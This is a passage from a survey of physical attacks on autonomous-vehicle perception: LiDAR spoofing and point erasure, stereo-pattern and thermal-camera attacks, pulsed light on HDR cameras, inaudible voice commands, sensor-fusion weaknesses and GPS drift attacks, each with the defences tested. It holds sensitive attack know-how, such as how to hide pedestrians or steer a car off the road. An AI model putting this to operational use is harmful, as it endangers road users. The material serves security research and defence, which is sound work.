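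The first of these synchronised attacks added about ten false points, and by 2020 the number had grown to 200. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15° of the sensor's view, so *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) searched for patterns of points that would exploit a weakness in the detector. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues placed more than 6,000 false points across 80° of the view of a VLP-16, an older LiDAR that most earlier studies had used. On that sensor, an attacker can reproduce a car's points directly, without having to exploit such a weakness.

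A detector that reports this car is interpreting its input correctly, so adversarial training has no error to correct. The result also means the 200-point limit assumed in some sensor-fusion studies is too low for this LiDAR.

Sato and colleagues replaced the norm budget with a model of what their equipment could do. If the attacker wants a point at position x, with the LiDAR at the origin, the point appears at

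x′ = x + (r + e + b) · x/‖x‖.

The factor x/‖x‖ keeps every error along the laser beam. The error e differs from point to point and has a standard deviation of about 10 cm. The error b, about 35 cm, shifts all the points in a scan together, so the false object jitters from one scan to the next. The term r is the error that the sensor adds by varying the timing of its pulses, and is zero for the VLP-16.

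### How newer LiDARs respond

Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDARs, six of them newer designs. Five of the six randomise the time between pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when the next one will come. The sixth, the Hesai XT32, appears to use a pulse fingerprint, sending pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accepting an echo only if the gap matches. Manufacturers added both features to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other, not for security. Even so, in the injection tests the attacker could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16.

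The standard deviation of the timing error r ranged from 1.5 m to 110 m, depending on the sensor. Sato and colleagues tested whether this error was enough to hide a false car's shape by inserting the car into recorded driving scenes at 15 distances and applying each sensor's measured error. The table shows how often PointPillars, a widely used LiDAR detector, reported the false car after training on different datasets.

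| Training data | Fixed pulse timing | Randomised timing (average of five sensors) |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The sensor's protection depends heavily on the detector behind it. The detector versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes detect a car from as few as ten points, so scattering the points hardly affects them. More randomness did not always help. With the KITTI version, the attack succeeded 2% of the time at the smallest timing error and 60% at the largest. This may be because any detection overlapping the false car's position counted as a success, even if scattered points had caused it.

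The XT32's fingerprint blocked most false pulses, but some matched the expected gap by chance and produced 113 points. Reducing a false car to 100 points lowered the attack success rate by only 3% on average, so the fingerprint did little against injection.

### Erasing a real object

Hiding a real object takes less precision than creating a false one. If the attacker sends pulses more often than the LiDAR fires, every measurement contains a false pulse and gives a random distance, so the object's shape is lost in noise. The attacker doesn't need to know the sensor's timing, so randomising it does not stop the false pulses from arriving.

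In the targeted area, this attack removed 78% of the points from the VLP-16, 80% from the Livox Horizon and 91% from the Intel L515, although the last two randomise their timing. It removed only 2% from the XT32, which uses fingerprinting. Fingerprinting helped much more here than against injection, because a hundred stray points can be enough to fake a car, but an attacker has to remove many more to hide one.

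In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported that an adaptive attack defeats the fingerprint. It uses partial knowledge of the scan to concentrate false pulses on the period when the LiDAR measures the target, so more of them match the expected gap. The attack removed 96% of the points in a pedestrian-sized area from the XT32 and all of them from another fingerprinted LiDAR, the Hesai AT128. The earlier attack had removed at most about 20% of the points from either.

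The same team tested both attacks from the roadside, with a laser that tracked an approaching car. The next table gives results at 60 km/h, comparing the reported attack success rate with how often the detector missed a pedestrian when there was no attack. The earlier attack targeted the Horizon, and the adaptive one targeted the AT128.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
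|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The Horizon results are strong. The pedestrian stayed hidden until the car was about 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. The AT128 results are harder to interpret, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at close range even without the attack. At 20–30 metres, the attack success rate is no higher than this ordinary miss rate. The adaptive attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres, but its effect close to the pedestrian is hard to determine from this test.

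Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at about 5 km/h when attacked. It used an older LiDAR without either protection, so the crash does not show how a vehicle with a newer sensor would behave.

Vehicles also use LiDAR to work out their own position by matching each scan to earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) injects moving false points to disrupt this matching. The attack relies on a known scan pattern, so timing randomisation should hinder it for the same reason it hinders the injection of a false car.

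### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates depth from the difference between their images. A nearby object appears at noticeably different horizontal positions in the two pictures, while a distant one hardly shifts. This shift is the disparity d, and the depth is

Z = f · B/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. With f = 700 pixels and B = 0.12 m, f · B is 84. A disparity of 8.4 pixels then means a depth of 10 m, and 4.2 pixels means 20 m.

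To find the disparity, the camera must match each patch in the left image to the same patch in the right one. Repeating stripes make this ambiguous. If the stripes are p pixels apart, a patch looks the same at disparities of d, d + p and d − p. In the example above, stripes 4.2 pixels apart on an obstacle at 10 m also fit depths of 6.7 m (84/12.6) and 20 m (84/4.2). The same error in pixels moves the obstacle much farther from the camera than toward it, because depth is inversely proportional to disparity.

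In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to control the estimated depth of real obstacles. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, both of which influence the match an algorithm selects.

The attack needed no gradients or access to a neural network, yet it affected three deep-learning depth models, two classical matching algorithms and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking. Tests at speeds up to 40 km/h took place in CARLA, a driving simulator.

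Matching errors also occur without an attacker. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) gives the stripes of a fence as an example. In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and a small pattern could be enough to cause errors.

*DoubleStar* (2021), an earlier attack, used bright light instead of stripes. It showed that a stereo algorithm can mistake two separate light sources, one prominent in each image, for a single object. The algorithm then calculates a depth from their positions and reports an obstacle in empty space.

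### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) picture. The short exposures keep detail in bright areas, and the long ones bring out dark areas. The method assumes that the light stays the same throughout.

Suppose a patch of the scene sends the camera 10 units of light per millisecond. A 1 ms exposure collects 10 units and a 16 ms exposure collects 160, so both imply the same brightness. If a flash adds 100 units during the longer exposure only, that exposure implies a brightness of 16.25 instead of 10, and the merging software has to reconcile two different values for the same patch.

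In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) produced this conflict with a pulsed light, without access to the cameras or exact synchronisation with them. The attack made half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro, and 33.7% of those from a Wyze security camera, extremely dark compared with frames taken under steady light. A bright light can darken a picture because a merging algorithm may discard an overexposed frame, and at night the long exposure holds most of the visible detail. Other cameras produced glare or overexposure instead.

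The pulsed light triggered the Wyze camera's low-visibility response in all ten trials. Neither of the two controls, steady light and randomly timed flashes, triggered it in any of ten trials. This is good evidence that the timing of the light matters, not just its strength.

In a test with OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, 23.0% of frames became severely dark around a traffic cone, and the interface stopped displaying the planned path. But the vehicle was stationary, and Domeke and colleagues did not establish which part of OpenPilot had failed. The attack works best in the dark, at short range and close to the camera's line of sight. It targets only cameras that take their exposures one after another.

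### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras can detect pedestrians at night or in fog by their body heat. They record thousands of temperature levels but usually send the detector a picture with only 256 shades of grey. A processing step called equalisation divides these shades among the temperatures.

Equalisation normally gives more shades to rarer temperatures so that faint objects stand out. When temperatures in a scene vary widely, a common method instead spreads the shades evenly, so a hot object uses up much of the range. If a scene spans 40 degrees, a pedestrian 10 degrees warmer than the background differs from it by 64 shades. If a heat source stretches the span to 200 degrees, the difference shrinks to 13 shades and the pedestrian fades into the background.

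Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, showed that attackers can exploit this weakness with an invisible heat source. In their tests, it cut the mean average precision (mAP) of pedestrian detectors by up to 50%, and that of models that combine thermal and ordinary cameras by 45%.

They also found two ways to create false obstacles. A thermal camera regularly recalibrates its pixels, and a warm shape in view at that time can leave a false image that appears minutes after the heat source has gone. Heat can also reflect inside the camera and produce a ghost image in the shape of its source. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attacks had success rates of up to 100% for hiding pedestrians and up to 91% for creating false obstacles.

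Attackers can also deceive a thermal detector by changing the scene. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) cites an attack in which a board of small light bulbs reduced a detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5%. This type of attack requires less knowledge of the camera but more control over the scene. Bhupathiraju and colleagues assume the attacker knows the camera's equalisation settings and recalibration period, though an attacker can learn these from manuals and tests on a similar camera.

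### Film over the lens

*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes what researchers in Munich call a perspective-shift attack. They place light-bending tape over a camera or LiDAR, which makes the sensor register objects in slightly wrong directions. Bending the view by 1° would displace an object 50 metres away by 0.87 m (50 · tan 1°), which could put a car on the wrong side of a lane marking.

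The attacker has to touch the vehicle to apply the film, but afterwards needs no laser, timing or line of sight, and the distortion lasts until someone removes the film. LiDAR pulse fingerprints would not help, because the echoes are genuine. The film also changes the LiDAR beam's direction without the sensor detecting it, so the attacker is no longer limited to moving points along the beam.

### Ultrasound and laser light in microphones

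Microphones can turn signals that people cannot hear into clear speech. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed this with DolphinAttack, which used an ultrasonic loudspeaker to send commands to voice assistants, including Siri and Alexa. The attack relies on a slight non-linearity in the microphone and its amplifier.

Let m(t) be the recorded command. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency ω, which gives s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(ωt). This signal contains only ultrasound. But if the microphone's output includes a small term proportional to s(t)², then part of that term is

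½ + m(t) + ½m(t)².

The command m(t) is back in the audible range. The device filters out the remaining ultrasound, as it would with any recording, and passes the command to the recogniser.

In Light Commands (2020), Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues used a laser instead of ultrasound. They varied the beam's brightness to match a voice command, and the tiny microphones in smart speakers and phones responded as if to sound. The laser worked from up to 110 metres away, including through windows, whereas DolphinAttack worked over a couple of metres at most.

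Neither attack needs an adversarial example. The recogniser transcribes the command correctly, so training it to resist perturbations doesn't help.

The two studies led to different hardware proposals. Designers can counter ultrasound by making the microphone less sensitive above the audible range. This has to happen before the non-linear stage, because a later filter cannot separate the recovered command from real speech. They can counter lasers with a cover that blocks any straight path from the opening to the microphone's diaphragm. A device with several microphones can also compare their signals, since sound reaches all of them while a narrow beam may reach only one. Software can help detect ultrasound attacks by looking for the faint low-frequency trace that the term ½m(t)² leaves and ordinary speech lacks.

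### Remedies in the sensor and in the model

A model cannot undo every sensor attack. If a false car and a real one produce the same point cloud, any detector that receives only that cloud must produce the same output for both. A defense inside the sensor can use information that is missing from the sensor's final output, such as the shape of a laser pulse or the separate exposures combined into an HDR image.

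Three of the studies above, or their successors, measured remedies of this kind.

| Attack | Remedy | Measure | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing LiDAR points | Check the gap and strength of paired pulses | Points measured correctly | 0% | 73% |
| Pulsed light on HDR | Reject inconsistent exposures before merging | Median brightness error | 60.46% | 12.60% |
| Heat on equalisation | Detect and correct the change in processing | Loss of mAP | 50% | 4% |

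The LiDAR result comes from Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*. Their chip is designed to send two pulses with a random gap Δt and a random ratio of strengths r. It accepts an echo only if the measured values, marked with hats, satisfy

|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are small tolerances. Both pulses reflect from the same surface and lose the same share of their light, so a genuine echo keeps its ratio. A stream of false pulses that happens to match the gap will usually have the wrong ratio.

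Changing the ratio also avoids the extra laser power that longer fingerprints require. Sato and colleagues note in the roadside study that doubling the number of pulses doubles the power, which may harm people's eyes.

The 73% comes from a proof of concept in which Nonaka and colleagues scanned an indoor scene twice, at two laser strengths, and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. The chip does not yet make the check in real time. The researchers tested only the earlier removal attack, although an adaptive one had already defeated fingerprints based on the gap alone. A copy of the sensor's own pulse pair would have the right gap and ratio, so defending against relay attacks requires another method.

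The remaining 27% of points probably include echoes that the false pulses drowned out, and rejecting those pulses cannot recover the echoes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) instead tries to recover them from the full record of light that reached the sensor. This combines the two kinds of remedy, because a neural network reconstructs the echoes but needs data that an ordinary point cloud omits.

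The other remedies may not need new hardware. Domeke and colleagues' check identified the corrupted exposure in all 756 attacked cases and rejected no clean exposures. However, they ran it on night scenes in their own merging software, and manufacturers would have to add it to the camera's firmware. The thermal defences are signal-processing algorithms. For stereo, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective against their attack. Their own defence uses the similarity scores of competing matches to recognise an ambiguous pattern and suppress the wrong depth.

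Defenses in the model are easier to add to existing vehicles than changes to the sensor, and some attacks leave visible traces. The noise from a LiDAR removal attack looks unlike any normal scene, so Sato and colleagues expect a simple measure of randomness to detect it. The vehicle could then slow down, which is safer than driving on as if the road were empty. However, an attacker could still disrupt traffic this way, and detecting the noise does not reveal the pedestrian it hides.

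Geometry can also reveal a false object, since a solid object blocks the laser and leaves an empty shadow behind it. But Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, in *Invisible but Detected*, used false shadows to deceive LiDAR detectors, then built a validator that stopped the attack every time in their tests.

Changing the detector's sensitivity makes one attack harder and the other easier. If the detector reports a car from only ten points, an attacker can create a false car with a handful of fake points but has to remove nearly every real point to hide a real car. Requiring hundreds of points makes false cars harder to create but real ones easier to hide.

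## When one deceived sensor misleads a fused system

An attacker who deceives one of a vehicle's sensors still has to mislead the software that combines data from all of them. Data from a sensor that wasn't attacked may outweigh the false data, but merging the two can also spread the error into everything the software computes afterwards.

### Three ways to combine sensors

Input-level fusion merges the raw data. The software can turn a LiDAR scan into a depth map, align it with the camera image, and give one network the colour and depth of every pixel.

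Feature-level fusion gives each sensor its own encoder, a network that turns raw data into features, and then merges the features. Many recent detectors place camera and LiDAR features on a shared overhead map of the road. Others use attention to set how much each feature from one sensor draws on features from the other.

Decision-level fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data, then combines the detections. The open-source driving systems Autoware.ai and Baidu Apollo work this way.

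In one common detector design, a camera network finds a car in the image, and a second network works out the car's position using only the LiDAR points in that direction. If the camera network misses the car, the second network never receives the car's LiDAR points.

Researchers often speak of "early" and "late" fusion instead, but they disagree about where feature-level fusion belongs. Wang and colleagues, who extended the attack problem to several sensors, call it late, while Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) call it early in *Fusion Is Not Enough*.

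Cheng and colleagues use a small example to show how an error spreads in feature-level fusion. Suppose that the image encoder produces two features, a₁ and a₂, and the LiDAR encoder produces three, b₁ to b₃. The next layer computes fused features

cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃.

If an attack changes the camera feature a₁ by Δ, every fused feature cᵢ changes by wᵢ₁Δ. With Δ = 4 and weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, the three fused features shift by 2, −1.2 and 0.4. The LiDAR features do not change, but a later layer that receives only the fused values cannot separate the camera's contribution from the LiDAR's. This mixing starts in the first layer in input-level fusion, while in decision-level fusion the error stays within one sensor's list of detections until the software combines the lists.

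### Averaging, accepting either or requiring both

Suppose a system scores each sensor's evidence for an object ahead, averages the scores, and reports an object if the average is at least 1. The camera and the LiDAR each score 2 for a real car and 0 for an empty road. An attacker who lowers the camera's score for a car to −1 reduces the average from 2 to (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so the system misses the car even though the LiDAR evidence is as strong as before.

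The software could instead report an object whenever either sensor's score reaches 1. It would then still detect the car through the LiDAR, but an attacker could make it report a car on an empty road by deceiving just one sensor. Requiring both sensors to detect an object prevents this but lets an attacker hide a real car by deceiving either one.

| Rule | Fall in one score that hides the car | Rise in one score that invents a car |
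|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | more than 1 | 1 |
| Average of two | more than 2 | 2 |
| Either sensor is enough | impossible | 1 |
| Both sensors must agree | more than 1 | impossible |

Averaging two sensors' scores doubles the change an attacker must make to one of them, but the attacker can still hide an object or create a false one. Requiring both sensors to detect an object, or accepting a detection from either, also affects ordinary errors. If each sensor independently misses 5% of objects, requiring both raises the share missed to 9.75%, while accepting either lowers it to 0.25%. Requiring both reduces false alarms, and accepting either increases them.

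No rule for combining two sensors can prevent both hidden and invented objects if an attacker can fully control either sensor. If no change to the camera image can hide a car that the LiDAR detects, then the LiDAR evidence is enough for a detection whatever the camera shows. An attacker who can reproduce that evidence can therefore make the system detect a car that isn't there. To prevent both failures, a defender needs a limit on what the attacker can do to a sensor, or a third source of information.

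### Evidence that a second sensor helps

Wang and colleagues compared single-sensor and fused versions of YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. The detectors had to draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the camera image. The table gives their mAP on clean data from two collections of driving recordings.

| Version | Waymo | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.322 | 0.441 |
| LiDAR only | 0.238 | 0.323 |
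| Input-level fusion | 0.361 | 0.478 |
| Feature-level fusion | 0.350 | 0.450 |

The fused versions also resisted attacks on a single sensor better than the version that used only that sensor. This held for attacks on both the image and the LiDAR points, whether the attacker could alter the whole input or only the area around cars. The gain was largest when the attacker could alter the whole image. In that case, input-level fusion did much better than the camera alone and also beat feature-level fusion, but the two fusion methods hardly differed under the other attacks.

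Some of the resistance to LiDAR attacks may arise because Wang and colleagues converted the point cloud into a depth map, which partly smooths out small shifts of individual points. AVOD, a fusion detector that uses a top-down view of the points and preserves those shifts, was much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks.

Adversarial training often made the fused models worse. Training the input-level model against attacks on the whole image lowered its clean mAP on Waymo from 0.361 to 0.200. The model also became much less robust to LiDAR attacks, and less robust to image attacks except at budgets so large that every model did badly.

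Training against attacks on the whole LiDAR scan did less damage. Clean mAP fell to 0.301, and the model resisted attacks on the whole scan better than before. But it became more vulnerable to attacks that altered only the points around cars, and usually to image attacks too.

Training on both channels together avoided some of these problems, but the gains were small. The jointly trained input-level model did slightly better than the original against attacks on the whole image or the whole scan. Every jointly trained model did worse than the original against LiDAR attacks confined to cars.

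Wang and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to an unrealistically strong attacker. One model trained against whole-image attacks drew very large boxes that contained the car but no longer located it precisely. Restricting the training attacks to the area around cars did less harm, and in joint training it almost always produced the most robust model, even against attacks on the whole input.

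The training method may also partly explain the result. To save time, the team trained on one-step FGSM examples with random starting points but tested with the stronger PGD. However, the same method made the camera-only model more robust at small budgets, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Camera patches that defeat camera-LiDAR models

LiDAR contributes most of the accuracy in 3D object detection. On nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, the fusion model BEVFusion-PKU reaches an mAP of 0.679, compared with 0.649 for a version trained on LiDAR alone and 0.227 for one trained on the camera alone. The camera's smaller contribution doesn't mean that an attack on it would do little harm.

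Cheng and colleagues tested this on six fusion models. They first mapped which parts of the image most affected each model's detections. They optimised a perturbation together with a mask that set where it applied, and penalised the mask for covering more of the image, so it stayed strong only where changing the image helped the attack most. In four models, the sensitive areas were mainly the objects. In BEVFusion-PKU and BEVFusion-MIT, they covered the whole scene, including the road.

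They then designed two kinds of printable patch. One lay on the road in front of a stationary vehicle and was meant to hide everything nearby. The other covered about a ninth of the back of the vehicle ahead and was meant to hide only that vehicle. Neither attack altered the LiDAR data. The table gives mAP for the road patch and the target vehicle's detection score for the vehicle patch.

| Model | mAP, no patch | mAP, road patch | Target score, no patch | Target score, patch |
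|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The road patch harmed only the two BEVFusion models. The patch on the vehicle worked on all six models, lowering the vehicle's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. Cheng and colleagues counted a detection only if its score was at least 0.3, so the models usually missed the vehicle. They still detected other objects as well as before.

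Training BEVFusion-PKU without the camera lowers its mAP by 0.03 on nuScenes, but the road patch lowered it by 0.47 in the test scene. Although the two figures come from different test data, a gap this large suggests that a sensor's usual contribution to accuracy is a poor predictor of the harm it can do when an attacker controls it.

According to Cheng and colleagues, the image encoder causes the weakness to road patches. Both BEVFusion models use a Swin Transformer, whose attention layers can carry information across the image. Models with ResNet encoders, which apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, were sensitive mainly around objects. When the team retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, its sensitive regions moved towards the objects. This change might protect a vehicle from a patch on the road, but all the models with ResNet encoders still failed when the patch was on the target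 object.

The attacks assume full knowledge of the model, and each main test used a single driving scene. The attacks also weaken with distance. In a separate test of BEVFusion-PKU, a larger road patch cut mAP by 65% at 7 metres but by less than 1% at 10 metres. The physical test used real photographs of pedestrians and a printed patch, but paired them with LiDAR scans from similar scenes in nuScenes. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

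Cheng and colleagues did not attack a decision-level system, in which a camera patch would corrupt only the camera's detections and the result would depend on how much weight the system gives them.

### False LiDAR points in line with a real car

Attacks on LiDAR show more clearly when the second sensor helps. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton and colleagues first added false points in the shape of a car without regard to the camera image. This generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion detectors tested. It succeeded more often against the fourth, EPNet, but nearly 40% of EPNet's detections were false even on clean data.

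The team then designed an attack that is consistent with the camera image. A single camera cannot measure distance, so a car's outline in the image fits an object anywhere along the same lines of sight. These lines bound a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that starts at the camera and widens with distance. If the attacker places false points in a real car's frustum, either in front of the car or behind it, they appear consistent with the image. The attacker has to know roughly where the car is, but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

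In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 real LiDAR points. Hallyburton and colleagues added a random cluster of 20 false points about 7 metres behind it. The detector, Frustum PointNet, reported a car at the false position and none at the real one. It allows only one object per frustum, so detecting the false car meant missing the real one.

The main test covered more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven detectors, three that use only LiDAR and four that also use a camera. For nearly every target car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of false points created a false object. At 35 metres, some combination also hid about half of the real cars from every detector except EPNet.

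These figures show how many cars are open to attack. An attacker who has to choose one combination in advance would succeed less often. But the attacker doesn't need many points. The smallest number that worked usually averaged below 20, and success levelled off at about 60.

The attack also fooled Baidu Apollo, which uses decision-level fusion. The team altered recorded LiDAR data, ran Apollo on it, and replayed the resulting commands in a driving simulator. Apollo detected the false points as a nearby object and braked hard in the middle of the lane.

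Defences that look for physically impossible objects did little to stop the attack. CARLO rejects a detected object if too many laser beams seem to pass through it, but at least 99.7% of successful attacks on the four fusion detectors still worked with CARLO in place. Shadow-Catcher, which checks the empty region behind an object, stopped between 9% and 42% of the attacks but also rejected at least 64% of the real objects.

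Hallyburton and colleagues produced the false points with a real laser, but only while the laser and the victim's LiDAR were stationary. The LiDAR was a VLP-16, and a compact cluster of false points would be much harder to form on newer models that randomise their pulse timing.

### Why the results differ

The results partly conflict because the experiments compared different things. Wang and colleagues found that a fused model did better than a camera-only model under the same image attack. Cheng and colleagues' results were similar. The patch on the target vehicle lowered the camera-only BEVFormer's score by 90% and the fusion models' scores by an average of 79%. Fusion reduced the damage, but not enough to keep the vehicle detected.

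A camera patch cannot affect a LiDAR-only model. Adding a camera improves the model's performance on clean data but gives the attacker another input to alter. Whether fusion improves security therefore depends on which sensor the attacker can reach.

Whether fusion helps also depends on the size of the attack. In the example with two scores, averaging protects the car against any fall of up to 2 in one score, while a single sensor fails after a fall of just over 1. Researchers will therefore find that fusion helps if they test small attacks and that it fails if they test large ones. Wang and colleagues limited the change to each pixel and measured how mAP fell as the limit rose. Cheng and colleagues limited the area of the patch but allowed any colours within it.

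A second sensor helps against LiDAR spoofing if its data contradicts the false data, as when a camera shows an empty road where the LiDAR data contains a false car. It helps much less if the false data concerns something the second sensor cannot measure, such as distance for a single camera. An accuracy test on clean data would not reveal this weakness, because the camera and the LiDAR normally agree.

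### Models that depend too much on one input

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-Modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, offer a mathematical explanation of why attacks on one input often work better than attacks on another. They study a classifier with two encoders whose features feed a single linear layer, a simple form of feature-level fusion. For a correct label y and the closest wrong label j, the model's lead for the correct label is

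c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β.

- ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the margins. Each measures how clearly one input's features separate the two labels.
- c₁ and c₂ are the integration factors, which set how strongly each margin affects the final score.
- β is a constant that does not depend on the input.

An attack succeeds when it reduces the lead to zero. How quickly it can do so also depends on τ₁ and τ₂, which limit how much each margin can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. Yang and colleagues prove that an attacker who alters both inputs needs a perturbation of size at least

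(c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²).

If the attacker can alter only input 1, the denominator becomes c₁τ₁. Suppose the lead is 6, with c₁τ₁ = 4 for sound and c₂τ₂ = 1 for video. The guaranteed radius is then 1.5 if the attacker alters only the sound and 6 if they alter only the video. If they alter both, the radius is 6/√17, or about 1.46, so adding the video to an attack on the sound barely lowers it.

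Such an imbalance can arise in ordinary training. Once the model can classify the training data well from the input that is easier to learn, further training teaches it little about the second input. The second input ends up with a small margin, which lowers the lead, and the first gets a large integration factor. If the first input is also easy to perturb, the model is vulnerable to attacks on it. On Kinetics Sounds, a collection of videos with sound, attacks on the audio were more effective than attacks on the picture, both with ordinary training and with three existing robustness methods.

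The remedy, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training, first enlarges the margin of the less reliable input so that the model learns more from it, then adjusts the integration factors to raise the guaranteed radius. The margin and the integration factors normally depend on the same classifier weights, so improving one can worsen the other. Yang and colleagues therefore restructure the classifier to separate them. They report better accuracy and robustness on three datasets, against attacks on one input and on both.

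The formula gives only a lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs, so a smaller bound for sound does not prove that sound is easier to attack, although the experiment supports that conclusion. The proof also assumes a linear layer after the encoders, whereas the detectors that Cheng and colleagues attacked use more complex fusion.

With that caution, the formula may help explain two of the results above. Most camera-LiDAR detectors rely more on LiDAR, yet camera patches defeat them. The formula uses the product cτ, so an input with a small integration factor can still be a weak point if an attacker can change its features a lot. The lead also appears in the bounds for both inputs. If adversarial training on the image reduces the lead, as the drop in clean mAP suggests, the model becomes easier to attack through the LiDAR as well.

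### How false GPS takes over a fused position

Self-driving cars also combine sensors to work out their own position, often with a Kalman filter. The filter stores an estimate x of the position and its variance P, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Motion sensors predict how the car has moved since the last update, which adds uncertainty and raises P. GPS, or a match between a LiDAR scan and a map, then supplies a measured position z with variance R. In one dimension, the update is

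K = P/(P + R), x_new = x + K(z − x), P_new = (1 − K)P.

K is the gain, the share of the difference between measurement and estimate that the filter accepts. Suppose R is 0.04 m², which corresponds to a typical error of 20 cm. If P is 0.01 m², the gain is 0.2, and a GPS position that is wrong by 40 cm moves the estimate by 8 cm. If P is 0.16 m², the gain is 0.8, and the same error moves the estimate by 32 cm.

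Most systems also have an outlier test, which rejects a measurement if

(z − x)²/(P + R) > 3.841.

Ordinary errors exceed this threshold about 5% of the time. When the filter is less certain, P is larger, so the test accepts larger errors and the filter gives them more weight. The next table shows the effect, assuming the estimate was correct before the attack and the LiDAR position also has R = 0.04.

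| | P = 0.01 | P = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Largest GPS error that passes the test | 0.44 m | 0.88 m |
| Resulting shift of the estimate | 0.09 m | 0.70 m |
| P after the update | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Largest disagreement with LiDAR that then passes | 0.43 m | 0.53 m |

In the left column, the next LiDAR position differs from the estimate by only 0.09 m, so it passes the test and pulls the estimate back. In the right column, it differs by 0.70 m, so the filter rejects the correct sensor's reading as an outlier, and nothing corrects the next false GPS position.

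Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this takeover in Baidu Apollo's position filter, which is normally accurate to about 5 cm. There, it builds up over several GPS readings. For each ten-second window in a four-minute recording of a real drive, the team searched for the most damaging false GPS positions. In 76% of the windows, even these could not move the estimate by 0.9 metres, the distance needed to push a car off a local road. Apollo receives five LiDAR positions for every GPS position, and these usually corrected the error in time.

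In 14% of the windows, however, the estimate moved by more than 2 metres. The error grew exponentially, much as it did when the researchers removed the LiDAR positions. These windows tended to begin with a high P or to contain LiDAR positions with a high R. In noise-free synthetic data, the estimate never moved by more than 8 cm, so a test in ideal conditions would have made the filter look safe.

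An attacker outside the car cannot observe P, the filter's uncertainty. Shen and colleagues therefore designed an attack that begins by adding a small constant error to the car's GPS position while the attacker watches from a following vehicle. If the car drifts noticeably within its lane, the filter is probably in an uncertain period, and the attacker then increases the error rapidly.

The team tested this on six recorded drives. When the attack could last two minutes, it moved the estimate far enough to push the car off the road in at least 97% of cases, and into oncoming traffic in at least 91%. Successful attacks took about 30 seconds on average. On the Apollo recording, the full attack reached the off-road goal in 98% of cases, compared with 14% for the constant error alone and 10% for the growing error alone, so timing accounted for most of the effect.

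Shen and colleagues got these rates by trying many combinations of attack settings and using the best for each drive. With settings chosen in advance by a more realistic procedure, the rates were 84% and 81%. They altered the GPS positions in recorded data and did not send false signals to a moving car. They assumed that the car steers by the fused position, without a separate check of the lane markings.

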